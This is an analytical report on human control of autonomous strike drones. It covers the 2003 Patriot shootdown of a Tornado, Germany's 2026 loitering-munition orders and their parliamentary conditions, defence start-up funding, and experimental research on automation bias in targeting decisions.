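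The most detailed account of any case here comes from the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). According to the report, as the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that such a missile was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to respond. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers automatically if the aircraft is friendly, and got no reply. They then fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

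The inquiry found several causes:

- **Classification:** the programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- **Training:** crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had little practice in recognising false alarms.
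- **Communications:** the battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to reach their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.
- **Identification:** the battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

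Route planning and unclear instructions to aircrew also contributed. Caplin (2004), a British minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

The crew were in the loop, because the missile would not have flown unless they fired it. But they had almost nothing with which to check the machine's classification. The IFF query was the only independent test they had, and it failed without anyone noticing. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training pushed them the other way. (Experiments can measure how readily people accept such classifications.)

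The F/A-18 case is less clear. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), records that the pilot died "upon approval to fire", so a person seems to have approved that shot as well.

| Case | Main evidence | Last human decision | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | UN panel's general account | Unknown | Unknown |
| "Terminator mode", Ukraine, 2024 | One manufacturer's word | Launch into an area | Two soldiers, reportedly |
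| V2U, Ukraine, from 2025 | Wreckage and observed flights | Probably before launch | Civilians, number unclear |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Wreckage, and code described by officials | Choice of petrol station, before launch | Three civilians |
| Patriot and Tornado, Kuwait, 2003 | Data recorder, wreckage, witnesses | Crew's decision to fire | Two aircrew |

### Why wreckage and video are rarely enough

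Public information "does not always establish the degree of human involvement in individual attacks", Anews wrote in November 2026. One reason is that the same parts serve several purposes. A Jetson computer can select targets, help with navigation or follow a vehicle that a pilot has locked onto. Calibre Defence points out that Helsing and Skydio also use Jetson computers. Ukrainian intelligence found one in a Russian Shahed, a long-range attack drone, together with equipment for streaming video. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* therefore refers only to "potential" AI capabilities.

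A missing antenna is better evidence because it rules out radio control, unless the explosion destroyed the antenna. Investigators would also have to check for a fibre-optic cable. Even after ruling out both radio and cable control, they would need the drone's software to find out how it selected a target.

A drone's settings leave no visible trace. Suppose two identical drones each hit a tank. In one case the operator confirmed the tank before the link failed, and in the other the software found it afterwards. The wrecks would look the same, and so would a reconnaissance drone's footage of the hits. Video from the attacking drone's own camera would at least show that it could still transmit. But attacks after the link has failed produce no such video, so the strikes that matter most here are the least likely to appear online.

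Four kinds of record would usually settle the question:

- **Target confirmation log:** who accepted or rejected each target, at what time, and the image that person saw.
- **Link status:** when the drone could receive commands and when the operator could see its video.
- **Settings:** the permitted types of target, the search area and the lost-link behaviour.
- **Software version:** including the recognition model and its detection threshold.

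Suppose a drone's link to its operator failed at 14:02 and it hit a truck at 14:09. If the operator had confirmed that truck at 14:01, a person chose it. If the log contains no confirmation and the settings allowed the drone to search without a link, the software chose it. If the settings required the drone to turn back, something malfunctioned, and engineers would need the exact software version to find out what. The ground station can store most of these records, so they would survive the explosion. Only a memory chip on the drone could record the seven minutes after the link failed, including whether the drone switched from the confirmed truck to another one.

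Investigators rarely get both a drone's wreckage and its crew's orders and logs. Ukraine has the wreckage of Russian drones but not the crews' orders or logs. Outsiders investigating a Ukrainian or German strike would depend on the army that carried it out for evidence. The Tornado inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, and it credited the US Army's cooperation for the accuracy of its account. Encryption is another obstacle, because makers have good reason to keep an enemy from reading the data on a captured drone. A European army could keep the encryption and require in the purchase contract that its own investigators hold the key.

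### Possible, but how common?

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a drone can select targets without an operator, and the V2U and Zaporizhzhia cases make it hard to argue that such drones are only theoretical. But case reports can't show how often software chooses the target, because that requires knowing both the number of attacks in which it did and the total number of attacks by such drones. The reports are also a poor sample, since both sides decide which wreckage and videos to publish.

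Broader assessments suggest that such attacks were rare until recently. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that both sides had so far used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise found in mid-2025 that such drones generally still needed an operator.

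That may already be out of date because of the Hornet. If the software selected the target in 5% of the 10,000 or more Hornet flights reported for summer 2026, that would be at least 500 cases, far more than all the individual attacks described in public. The share could also be close to zero, if crews nearly always confirm the target while the link still works. Researchers could determine the share from the Ukrainian units' confirmation logs, but not from the thirteen videos.

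## What contracts and investment reward

An army can use the purchase contract to ask for a log of every target confirmation, or for a drone that turns back when its link fails. Germany's 2026 orders give some idea of what buyers ask for in practice, because lawmakers argued about the terms in public. In the same months, the makers were raising billions from investors, who also expect something in return.

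### The decision of 25 February 2026

In April 2025 the Bundeswehr, which had no strike drones, bought some for testing from the German makers Helsing (the HX-2) and Stark (the Virtus), according to Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehr’s 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions*. By February 2026 the defence ministry wanted both in series production. Arab News' *Germany to order strike drones worth $638 million* (2026) reported a plan for first orders worth €536 million within a €4.3 billion framework contract. A framework contract sets the terms for later orders, and the buyer decides later how much to order. DroneXL gives the proposed ceilings as €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark.

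Stark's ceiling was probably twice as high because its drone costs about twice as much. About €270 million buys 4,300 HX-2s or 2,200 Virtuses, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. That is roughly €63,000 and €123,000 per drone, including any ground equipment and training in the orders. If later drones cost the same, the two ceilings would have paid for about 23,000 drones from each firm, which is consistent with the "tens of thousands" in *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), a notice from the news agency dpa.

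Defence contracts worth more than €25 million go to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. Connor and Shelton (2026), in *Germany news*, report that the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats (SPD) approved the first orders there on 25 February, while the Greens and the Left criticised them. Each firm got about €270 million, and the committee limited later orders.

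The best-known limit is a cap of €1 billion per maker. Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that the ministry needs a new approval for any order beyond it. Defense News instead reports that options could add €1 billion to each first order, bringing the total to nearly €1.27 billion per firm. Großwald writes that the ministry needs approval for every further order, even a small one. DroneXL, citing Reuters, gives a total of €1 billion per firm, as does Tassev's *Frische Milliarden für Rheinmetall* (2026) in the left-wing newspaper Junge Welt. The €1 billion total is probably right, since most of the accounts agree on it, and it would leave about €730 million per firm that the ministry could spend without a second vote.

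DroneXL describes the cap as a 53% cut to the framework. That seems too strong, because the ministry can still ask for the rest. In April the committee approved a framework of almost €2.4 billion for Rheinmetall, apparently with the same cap. This suggests that the large frameworks remain in place and the cap only determines when lawmakers vote again. Großwald's *Signal No. 2 · Bundestag loitering-munition* (2026) calls this "control-by-instalment".

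The lawmakers argued in their proposal that without parliamentary control there would be "a risk of billions in de facto budget commitments". Tassev adds that new defences or tactics can make a drone obsolete within months. StratPost's *German MPs Approve €540M Drone Buy* reports that even the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said nobody knew whether drones would stay as dominant as they are now. If the army had committed to buying 46,000 drones at once, it would have had trouble changing its plans later.

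The reported terms also include these.

- **Reporting:** the ministry has to report to the committee on the purchases before parliament approves more.
- **Qualification:** the drones have to pass technical tests before the ministry takes the full quantity, and the ministry can cancel if a maker fails them.
- **No duty to buy more:** the ministry does not have to order the optional quantity at all.
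- **Innovation clause:** the makers have to keep the drones up to date. Table.Media's *Procurement* (2026) gives the aim as technology that remains state of the art for years.

Some of these terms are better documented than others. osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering “Kamikaze” Drones* describes the qualification requirement and the freedom not to order more, though it gets the amounts wrong. Stark confirms the qualification requirement in its own announcement and promises several thousand drones within two years of qualifying. The cap and the reporting duty appear only in press accounts. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), the committee's agenda for that day, lists two framework contracts for the series purchase of medium-range loitering munitions. It marks the ministry's paper on one of them as restricted, Germany's lowest level of secrecy,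 and gives no conditions for either.

### Money, maturity and human control

None of the reported conditions concerns human control of targeting. According to osna.fm, though, the ministry expects the drone to find a target with its sensors and present it to the operator, who authorises the strike. The ministry emphasised that the operator keeps control of the entire engagement. That would rule out a drone that searches for its own target after losing contact. Taken literally, it would also rule out the HX-2 as Köhler describes it, because nobody can call that drone back if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. So the ministry probably meant that a person authorises each strike.

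A description in a press statement doesn't bind a manufacturer. The contracts may well contain technical requirements on target confirmation and lost-link behaviour, since an army has to specify what a weapon does when its radio fails. But the lawmakers' conditions concern money and technical maturity, and a manufacturer could meet all of them with a drone that gives its operator two seconds and a blurred picture to confirm a target.

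A few days before the vote, Tobias Pflüger complained in an article for IMI (2026), a German institute critical of armament, that Germany was buying its first dedicated attack drones without the ethical criteria for their use that had been central to its debate on armed drones in 2020 and 2021. He wrote that the public was instead arguing about whether the drones worked. Defense News partly supports this account, recalling that many lawmakers, including some in the SPD, used to hesitate to let the Bundeswehr arm its drones at all. "We have to adapt to the realities that exist in the world," said Andreas Schwarz, who speaks for the SPD on the defence budget.

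The budget committee could ask the ministry for an answer on targeting as easily as on price. It decides whether the ministry may spend more than €1 billion on a maker, and no other body in the German process seems to have as simple a way of getting an answer from the ministry. That is a reason for it to ask, even though one can fairly reply to Pflüger that a budget committee deals with budgets and that rules on the use of force belong in military orders and law.

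### Rheinmetall's order

DroneXL reports that Rheinmetall missed the February round because it had no working demonstrator when the Bundeswehr ran its tests. It demonstrated the FV-014 a week before the committee approved a third framework on 15 April. Defensemirror.com's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026) gives a firm order of almost €300 million, a framework of up to almost €2.4 billion, and around 2,500 drones. If the 2,500 drones belong to the first order, each costs about €120,000, close to the price of a Virtus. Tassev reports that the order also pays for ground stations, and Rheinmetall will do the first training. Table.Media's *Loitering Munition* reports that the makers attribute the price differences between the three drones to technology.

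The ministry said that buying from three makers at once leaves the army with two others if one never reaches series production, and that drones with different abilities give commanders more options. Rheinmetall's contract includes an innovation clause and lets the ministry withdraw if the FV-014 doesn't qualify.

"We want to treat everybody equally," Schwarz told Defense News, and the first orders are almost equal. The makers' published results were not, as the HX-2 had done far better in trials than the Virtus, and the FV-014 had no published hit rate. The first round of orders therefore rewarded firms for having a credible product. Schwarz argues that the second round will reward the better product, because having three makers lets lawmakers direct later money to the most capable. Keeping all three in the competition was reasonable, given how little such small trials can prove, but it means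 that no maker has yet gained or lost German money because of its results.

### Peter Thiel's stake

Most of the public argument in February was about Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data firm Palantir and owns part of Stark. He has funded far-right candidates, according to Connor and Shelton. "The fact is that Peter Thiel openly rejects our democracy," said Jeanne Dillschneider, a Green member of parliament, who complained that nobody knew how much influence he had at Stark and that the government couldn't explain it. DroneXL reports that her party colleague Sebastian Schäfer suggested that Stark replace Thiel with another investor.

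Table.Media's *Armaments* (2026) reported a week before the vote that Pistorius, too, had concerns about American investors in German defence firms and was to inform the committee about Thiel's influence. His ministry then sent lawmakers a confidential report. According to DroneXL, it concluded that Thiel held a passive minority stake through his firm Thiel Capital and had no operational authority. Stark also wrote to the Bundestag that Thiel owned less than 10% and had no supervisory board seat or special rights, according to FrenchWeb's *Défense*. Pistorius told reporters that Thiel had no insight into the firm's operations, and he and Schwarz said they were satisfied with a written commitment from Stark. The lawmakers' proposal didn't mention Thiel.

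Four months later Stark raised €500 million from investors including Founders Fund, which Thiel co-founded. Tech.eu's *Stark bags €500M in new funding* (2026) also lists the American firm Sequoia and the NATO Innovation Fund. Thiel's combined share may still be under 10%. But the ministry's report described a stake held through Thiel Capital before Founders Fund invested in this round, so the committee would need a new figure when Stark next asks for an order. A buyer that relies on an ownership limit should probably have the contract require notice of every later funding round.

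It's hard to see how a shareholder with under 10% and no board seat would affect what a Virtus does when it loses its link. He could gain information, but the written commitment covers that risk. A software update would matter much more for human control than his stake does, yet lawmakers obtained a written promise about the stake and, as far as anyone has reported, none about updates.

### What investors paid

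Rheinmetall's shares trade on the stock exchange, while the start-ups raise money in private rounds, in which investors buy new shares at an agreed price. A start-up's valuation is that price multiplied by its total number of shares. It reflects what a few investors expected when they agreed the price and doesn't measure sales or whether a drone works.

| Firm | Round | Raised | Valuation | Status |
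|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | June 2026 | €500 million | €3.2 or €3.5 billion | Accounts differ |
| Quantum Systems | July 2026 | $1.2 billion | $8 billion | Announced |
| Helsing | July 2026 | $1.8 billion | $18 billion | Announced |
| Tekever | September 2026 | $580 million | $6.4 billion | Announced, first part of the round |
| UFORCE | November 2026 | $700 million | $6 billion | Announced |
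| Quantum Systems | November 2026 | $100–150 million more | Over $10 billion | Unconfirmed |

Helsing's $1.8 billion round was the largest that any European defence start-up had raised, according to Defense News' *Helsing raises $1.8 billion in Europe’s biggest defense-startup round* (2026). It valued the firm at $18 billion, or nearly €16 billion, about 30% more than its reported valuation of €12 billion a year earlier. Dina (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*, notes that the deal had grown from the $1.2 billion first reported in May.

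Singsit (2026) reported in *German deftech Quantum Systems lands $1.2bn Series D at $8bn valuation* that the company more than doubled its valuation in July. The higher figure for November comes from three people who told the newspaper Handelsblatt about an extension of that round. *Quantum Systems* (2026), an article on the German stock-market site aktiencheck.de that relays the report, stresses that nobody had officially confirmed it. Tech.eu puts Stark's valuation at €3.5 billion, while Defense News and FrenchWeb put it at €3.2 billion.

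Only part of this money pays for strike drones. Quantum Systems and Tekever mostly make reconnaissance aircraft, and Helsing is also developing a fighter jet. Some investors are public bodies. The NATO Innovation Fund, financed by member states, holds shares in Stark, and Britain's National Wealth Fund co-led the round for UFORCE, a Ukrainian maker of drones for air, land and sea. A government that owns part of a weapons maker may learn more about the firm, but it also gains when the firm sells more, which gives it a small financial reason to hope that the tests go well.

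### Deterrence and European supply

The ministry and the firms justify the purchase on grounds of deterrence and operator safety. The drones will go first to the tank brigade that Germany is stationing in Lithuania, close to Russia. Stark's chief executive, Uwe Horstmann, called the order "an important contribution to European deterrence". A brigade that can hit vehicles 100 kilometres away can inflict heavier losses on an attacker, and the ministry points out that operators at that distance run less risk. The war in Ukraine gives the argument some support, since drones have made long stretches of the front there impassable for infantry.

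Deterrence is a reason to have large numbers of working drones soon, but it is less clearly a reason to oppose strict human control. A Russian planner would worry about 9,000 drones whether or not an operator had to confirm each target. The requirement would matter mostly where jamming stops operators from confirming targets. An army there has to choose between losing strikes and letting software pick the targets.

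The other ground is independence from foreign suppliers. Stark said it would spend part of its new money on "sovereign defence capabilities", and Helsing said after its funding round that it remained predominantly European-owned. Dina was unimpressed, pointing out that much of the money in that round came from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and a Canadian pension fund. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture arm, has invested in Stark, according to DroneXL.

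Foreign shareholders are probably a smaller problem than foreign parts. A bank with a minority stake can't stop a factory in Germany from delivering, but the American government might be able to if it restricted exports of the Nvidia computers that Helsing uses, or of some other part that no European firm makes. The strongest argument for independence, which the announcements rarely mention, is that a German ministry can question a German maker about its software, send inspectors, and take it to a German court, though this helps only if the ministry uses these powers. With an American or Israeli drone, it would have less access and perhaps no right to see the code.

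### Does competition weaken oversight?

Critics can point first to the rushed schedule. Tassev, citing the magazine Spiegel, reports that Pistorius gave up the usual development and testing cycles because time was short. Soldiers will instead test the drones and develop them further with the firms. The ministry told Defense News that testing and training in parallel would save time, and the outlet added that this approach typically increases risk. Crews may therefore form habits on a drone whose software will still change. If the confirmation screen turns out to be confusing, hundreds of operators may already have learned to work around it.

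Competition explains only some of that hurry. General Breuer set the deadline because of Russia, and a single state-owned maker would also have had to make the drones operational in Lithuania by 2027. The firms did push for speed, though. Pflüger reports that Horstmann welcomed a bill to speed up military procurement at a Bundestag hearing in November 2025. Johannes Arlt, who had been a deputy defence spokesman for the SPD in parliament before he joined Stark, was in the audience. Pflüger also reports that Gundbert Scherf worked at the defence ministry before he co-founded Helsing, and that a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper Bild now runs Helsing's communications. These careers show that the firms have access, but not that anyone broke a rule.

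The makers also compete by offering more autonomy. Rheinmetall advertises that one operator can control several FV-014s, with automated routines for navigation, target identification and prioritisation, and attack. It adds that the operator stays involved in the decision at all times. Helsing and Stark offer similar features, so a maker that insisted on one operator per drone would look outdated. The army has its own reason to want such features. It plans six drone units, and DroneXL puts the first at 60 to 150 soldiers. If the others are as large, 360 to 900 soldiers would share the 9,000 drones in the three first orders, or 10 to 25 drones per soldier. They would use those drones over weeks of fighting, but a commander with many drones and few crews will still want functions that let one person launch several at once.

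Price may matter as much. A zoom camera, a second radio link and a memory chip that survives the explosion each add to the price of a drone. Ukrainian crews reportedly complained about the HX-2's fixed camera, among other faults. If buyers compare drones by range, warhead and cost, a maker that adds a flight recorder has a worse offer on paper. This problem is common in procurement, and buyers usually solve it by requiring every maker to include the part.

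Pflüger also objects that the makers use the war to develop their products and then sell them as "war-tested". Both Helsing and Stark have had staff in Ukraine, and Stark is setting up a factory there. Articles on other companies show the sales value of use in the war. Tech.eu's *Ukrainian defencetech UFORCE raises $700M Series A at $6B valuation* (2026) uses "combat-tested" in its first lines. CNA's *Tekever raises $580 million as investors back Ukraine-honed defence tech firm* reports that Tekever won a British surveillance programme after more than 50,000 flight hours in Ukraine, and Exame's *Drones feitos em Portugal* (2026) values that contract at up to £400 million over ten years.

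It would be odd to blame a firm for supplying drones to a country that is under attack and wants them, and combat has exposed faults that trials in Germany missed. But flights at the front produce data on hits, jamming and crashes, and seldom show whether the people hit were soldiers or civilians, because nobody goes to look. A year of war can therefore make a drone much better at hitting targets without making it any better at avoiding civilians. The combat record also applies only partly to the Bundeswehr's drones, because it has ordered its own versions of both models.

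The orders so far are small compared with the valuations investors accepted. Helsing's valuation is nearly 60 times its first German order and about 16 times the €1 billion cap. Stark's is 12 or 13 times its first order. Helsing also sells other products, so the ratio for its drones alone would be lower, but both firms clearly need many more customers before their valuations look sensible. Stark is putting over 80% of its new money into research and manufacturing, and a factory built for thousands of drones loses money when it stands idle. Such a firm has a reason to sell to governments that ask fewer questions, and to resist a test that could delay delivery by six months. Rheinmetall's chief executive, Armin Papperger, warned in September 2025 that military drones could become the defence industry's "biggest bubble", though he was talking about rivals, which is a reason to discount the warning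 a little.

None of the reports on these rounds describes an investor asking a firm to loosen human control. Pressure to do so is an inference from the numbers, and financial incentives can also encourage caution. Helsing's shareholders would lose a great deal if a software error caused a drone to kill a busload of civilians, and a firm with $1.8 billion of new money can afford a long test campaign better than one that needs its next payment to survive.

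The criticism about secrecy seems the best supported. Two weeks before the vote on Rheinmetall's order, Spiegel reported that lawmakers had heard neither the price nor the number of drones. The ministry's report on Thiel was confidential, and the procurement office published no hit rates from November's live-fire tests. Some of this secrecy protects soldiers, because Russia could use details such as the range at which the FV-014 recognises a tank, but some protects a manufacturer from its competitors, which is a weaker reason to withhold information from the public. A public summary could include how long an operator has to confirm a target, or whether the drone attacks without a link, without helping a competitor much.

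### What three suppliers can do for the buyer

The reply to the critics is that a state has more bargaining power with three suppliers than with one. If the ministry depended on a single maker, it could not credibly threaten to cancel, because that would leave the brigade in Lithuania with nothing. With two others in production, it can cancel one contract and still supply the brigade. Staging the orders also strengthens the ministry's position. Each maker has received about €270 to €300 million and could receive about €700 million more before the next vote, so each has more to gain from the next order than it got from the last and will probably agree to an extra test.

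This is a good argument about the buyer's power, and most of the German conditions seem well designed to preserve it. How the ministry uses that power is a separate question. If qualification tests range, navigation and warheads, the makers will improve those. A test in which operators pick army trucks out of civilian traffic would lead them to improve the image operators see and the controls. If the ministry also gave credit for the Virtus's ability to fly home when nobody confirms a target, the other makers would probably copy it.

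The innovation clause is hard to reconcile with qualification because it obliges the maker to keep supplying software that the tests didn't cover. An army can have both if it has every update that affects target selection or lost-link behaviour retested, but this delays updates that the clause was meant to deliver quickly.

The ministry's bargaining position may also weaken. By 2027 the first unit will have trained on its drones, and a minister who cancelled then would have to justify leaving a brigade without them. Tekever's chief executive, Ricardo Mendes, expects a "tremendous consolidation" among defence firms and wants to buy some of them. Helsing is considering buying a cruise-missile maker, according to a Handelsblatt headline. It also works with Rheinmetall on military AI, so two of Germany's three suppliers are partners as well as rivals. A merger among the three would leave the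 ministry with the same contracts but less leverage.

Even with three healthy rivals, competition helps only against faults that one maker's drone has and another's lacks. If the HX-2 drifts off course and the Virtus doesn't, the army can buy the Virtus. But if all three drones require one tired operator to judge several small pictures within a minute, the army has no better product to switch to, and the makers have no reason to compete on the problem until a customer raises it. The budget committee will have a chance to raise it when the first maker reaches €1 billion, and could ask how many wrong targets the operators rejected in the tests and how many they let through.

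## Experiments and surveys on human supervision

Armies do not publish how many wrong targets their drone operators reject, but psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on a similar task. They show participants a picture, offer advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often participants accept it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. An operator may act on a wrong suggestion, such as when the software marks a tractor as a tank, or fail to act because the software raised no alarm, such as when it misses people beside a tank. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In a drone strike, this usually means that the army loses a target, but it can also get people killed. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,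 2026), the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

### Friend or enemy in seven seconds

The largest of these experiments had 9,000 participants in nine countries, including France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Participants practised on five pictures, with feedback, and then judged ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden. They had ten seconds for some pictures and seven for others.

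After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers told participants either that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still under way. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the influence of the advice, which was random and so must have agreed with the first answer about half the time, leaving little reason to change. If hardly anyone changed their answer in those rounds, participants gave way in roughly 45% of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

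Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how often people switched to the AI's answer depending on their background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, their experience with it and how much they had heard about it. People with the least background switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a little more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate how well they understand it. The 16% figure is based on few people, since three quarters of the participants scored below about a third of the maximum for AI background.

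The harder pictures made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Telling people that the AI was well tested made them only 1.7 points more likely to switch.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, where guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who can't do a task has good reason to take advice. The experiment therefore measures how readily people rely on software when they are unsure, and is weaker evidence of whether they would let it overrule something they can plainly see. A trained crew should be much better at telling a tank from a tractor, though perhaps not in a small, shaky picture.

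### Random advice on whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used more vivid stakes and gave participants worthless advice. Participants played the operator of an armed drone after being reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

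The robot gave its opinions at random. Participants did not know this, although the robot's introduction warned them that it could be wrong. In the laboratory experiment, 135 participants reversed their judgement in 58% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from 72% before the advice to 54% after a disagreement. In a second experiment, held online, 423 participants reversed their judgement in 67% of such rounds, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Participants changed their decisions about whether to fire about as often.

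When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their answer, but they became about 16% more confident in it, even though the agreement gave them no evidence. If an operator tells a supervisor they are sure, much of that confidence may therefore come from the software.

The robot's human manners, which drone software lacks, made little difference. People reversed their judgements 65% of the time with a version that gave its answers only as text on a screen, against 68% with the most human-like version. Participants were more reluctant to abandon the judgement "civilian" than the judgement "enemy", which is safer than the reverse.

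Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Probably the most important difference is that their participants could check the advice only against a fading memory, because the returning image contained no clue. Their position was similar to that of the Patriot crew of 2003, whose one independent test had failed without their knowing. An HX-2 operator can compare the software's proposal with a live picture. How much protection this gives depends on how good the picture is, and Ukrainian crews reportedly found it unstable.

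The experiments also seem to overstate how well people would supervise strike drones. Horowitz and Kahn's participants, like Holbrook's, gave their own answer before they heard the advice. The operator of a drone that searches for targets by itself sees the software's candidate first and may never form an independent view.

### Cadets and other experts

Later work by Horowitz and Kahn gives some reason to doubt their argument that the general public was a fair stand-in for the soldiers who would do this kind of task. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

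In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and the young civilians in 9.0%. The rates were 8.3% and 18.2% in rounds where the advice was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser was well tested as when they were told it was still in testing, while the young civilians treated both advisers alike.

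Kahn and colleagues lean towards military training as the explanation for the difference between cadets and civilians, but concede that they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years later than the civilians, after chatbots had become common. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice pictures right compared with the civilians' 52%. The statistical adjustment should remove some of that advantage, but perhaps not all.

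The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion a far larger problem than bias. That figure is probably misleading. The advice was right in only about half the rounds, and the study counts people as following it only if they changed their answer, so many of the supposed rejections must have come from people who already had the right answer. The same method understates bias in both groups, because someone who was wrong before receiving wrong advice, and stayed wrong, seems to count as having rejected it.

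Other research suggests that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three other studies that tested experts in this way found bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. Experts apparently check more, or know better what to check.

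In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. These answers are weak evidence against Holbrook's findings, because people's accounts of their own reasoning don't reliably show what influenced them, and Holbrook's participants would probably not have called themselves blind followers either. The tasks also differed. People may distrust a machine's judgement of whether a strike is right but still believe it when it identifies an object as a tank. In an HX-2 attack the software advises only on identification, so scepticism about a computer's morals would be of little help.

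Even an unbiased person may add errors. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments in which people compared photographs of faces with help from a simulated algorithm that was right more than 90% of the time. The help made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone would have, because they overruled it when it was right and missed its mistakes. In a strike, however, these two errors are not equally bad, so lower accuracy alone does not justify removing the operator. An operator who wrongly rejects five tanks and rightly rejects one school bus has made the system less accurate, but most people would still want that operator there.

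None of these experiments involved danger, and most lasted only minutes. Real crews work long shifts, often short of sleep. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* comes closer to those conditions. It tested trained military operators who searched for simulated undersea threats with software that marked possible targets, both when they were alert and after about 24 hours awake. The operators were available for only a short time, so none of them did the task tired and without the software. The experiment therefore can't establish by itself whether the markings help exhausted operators or make them less vigilant. Buyers of strike drones would want to know this, because tired operators have the most reason to rely on the software.

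### Eight drones in two minutes

Supervising several drones adds the problem of switching between them. According to *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a control interface for drone fleets, the operator has to notice what matters for each drone, understand what it means, and anticipate what will happen next. As the fleet grows, the operator moves back and forth between single drones and the whole mission, and can lose track of both. Separate camera feeds and flat maps make this worse, because the operator has to work out after each switch which way the drone is facing.

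Engineers estimate how many drones one person can handle with a measure called fan-out. In its simplest form it is

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

where activity time is how long a drone works usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs for it each time. A drone that can look after itself for two minutes and then needs 15 seconds of attention gives a fan-out of 120/15, or eight.

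By that standard one operator can supervise eight drones. If each drone proposes a target within the same two minutes, the operator has 15 seconds per target. Finding the right window and understanding the view might take five of those, leaving ten for the judgement, about as long as Horowitz and Kahn allowed for an aircraft. The proposals are unlikely to arrive evenly spaced, and if three come at once, the operator must either rush or leave two waiting.

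If one proposal in eight is wrong, ten of the 80 proposals the operator sees in 20 minutes of such work are wrong. An operator who catches 80% of the wrong ones lets two through, while one who catches 40% lets six through. Both rates are assumptions, but they are plausible. The young civilians in the West Point comparison resisted wrong advice about 80% of the time, on a generous count, and Holbrook's laboratory participants stuck to their own judgement in about 40% of disagreements with the robot.

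Even the worse operator prevents four wrong strikes out of ten, so a confirmation step still has some value when people do it badly. The greater danger is that an army will overestimate how many wrong strikes its operators prevent. A commander who approved a mission expecting two wrong strikes would get six if the operators caught only 40%.

Better software would help less than one might hope. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. If an improved model made only five wrong proposals in those 80, but operators had come to trust it and caught only half of them, two or three would get through, which is no better than the old software with an alert operator. This is not a reason for an army to prefer worse software, since operators are not always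 alert. But when a new version is more accurate on the test range, an army can't assume that operators will catch the same share of its errors as they did with the previous version.

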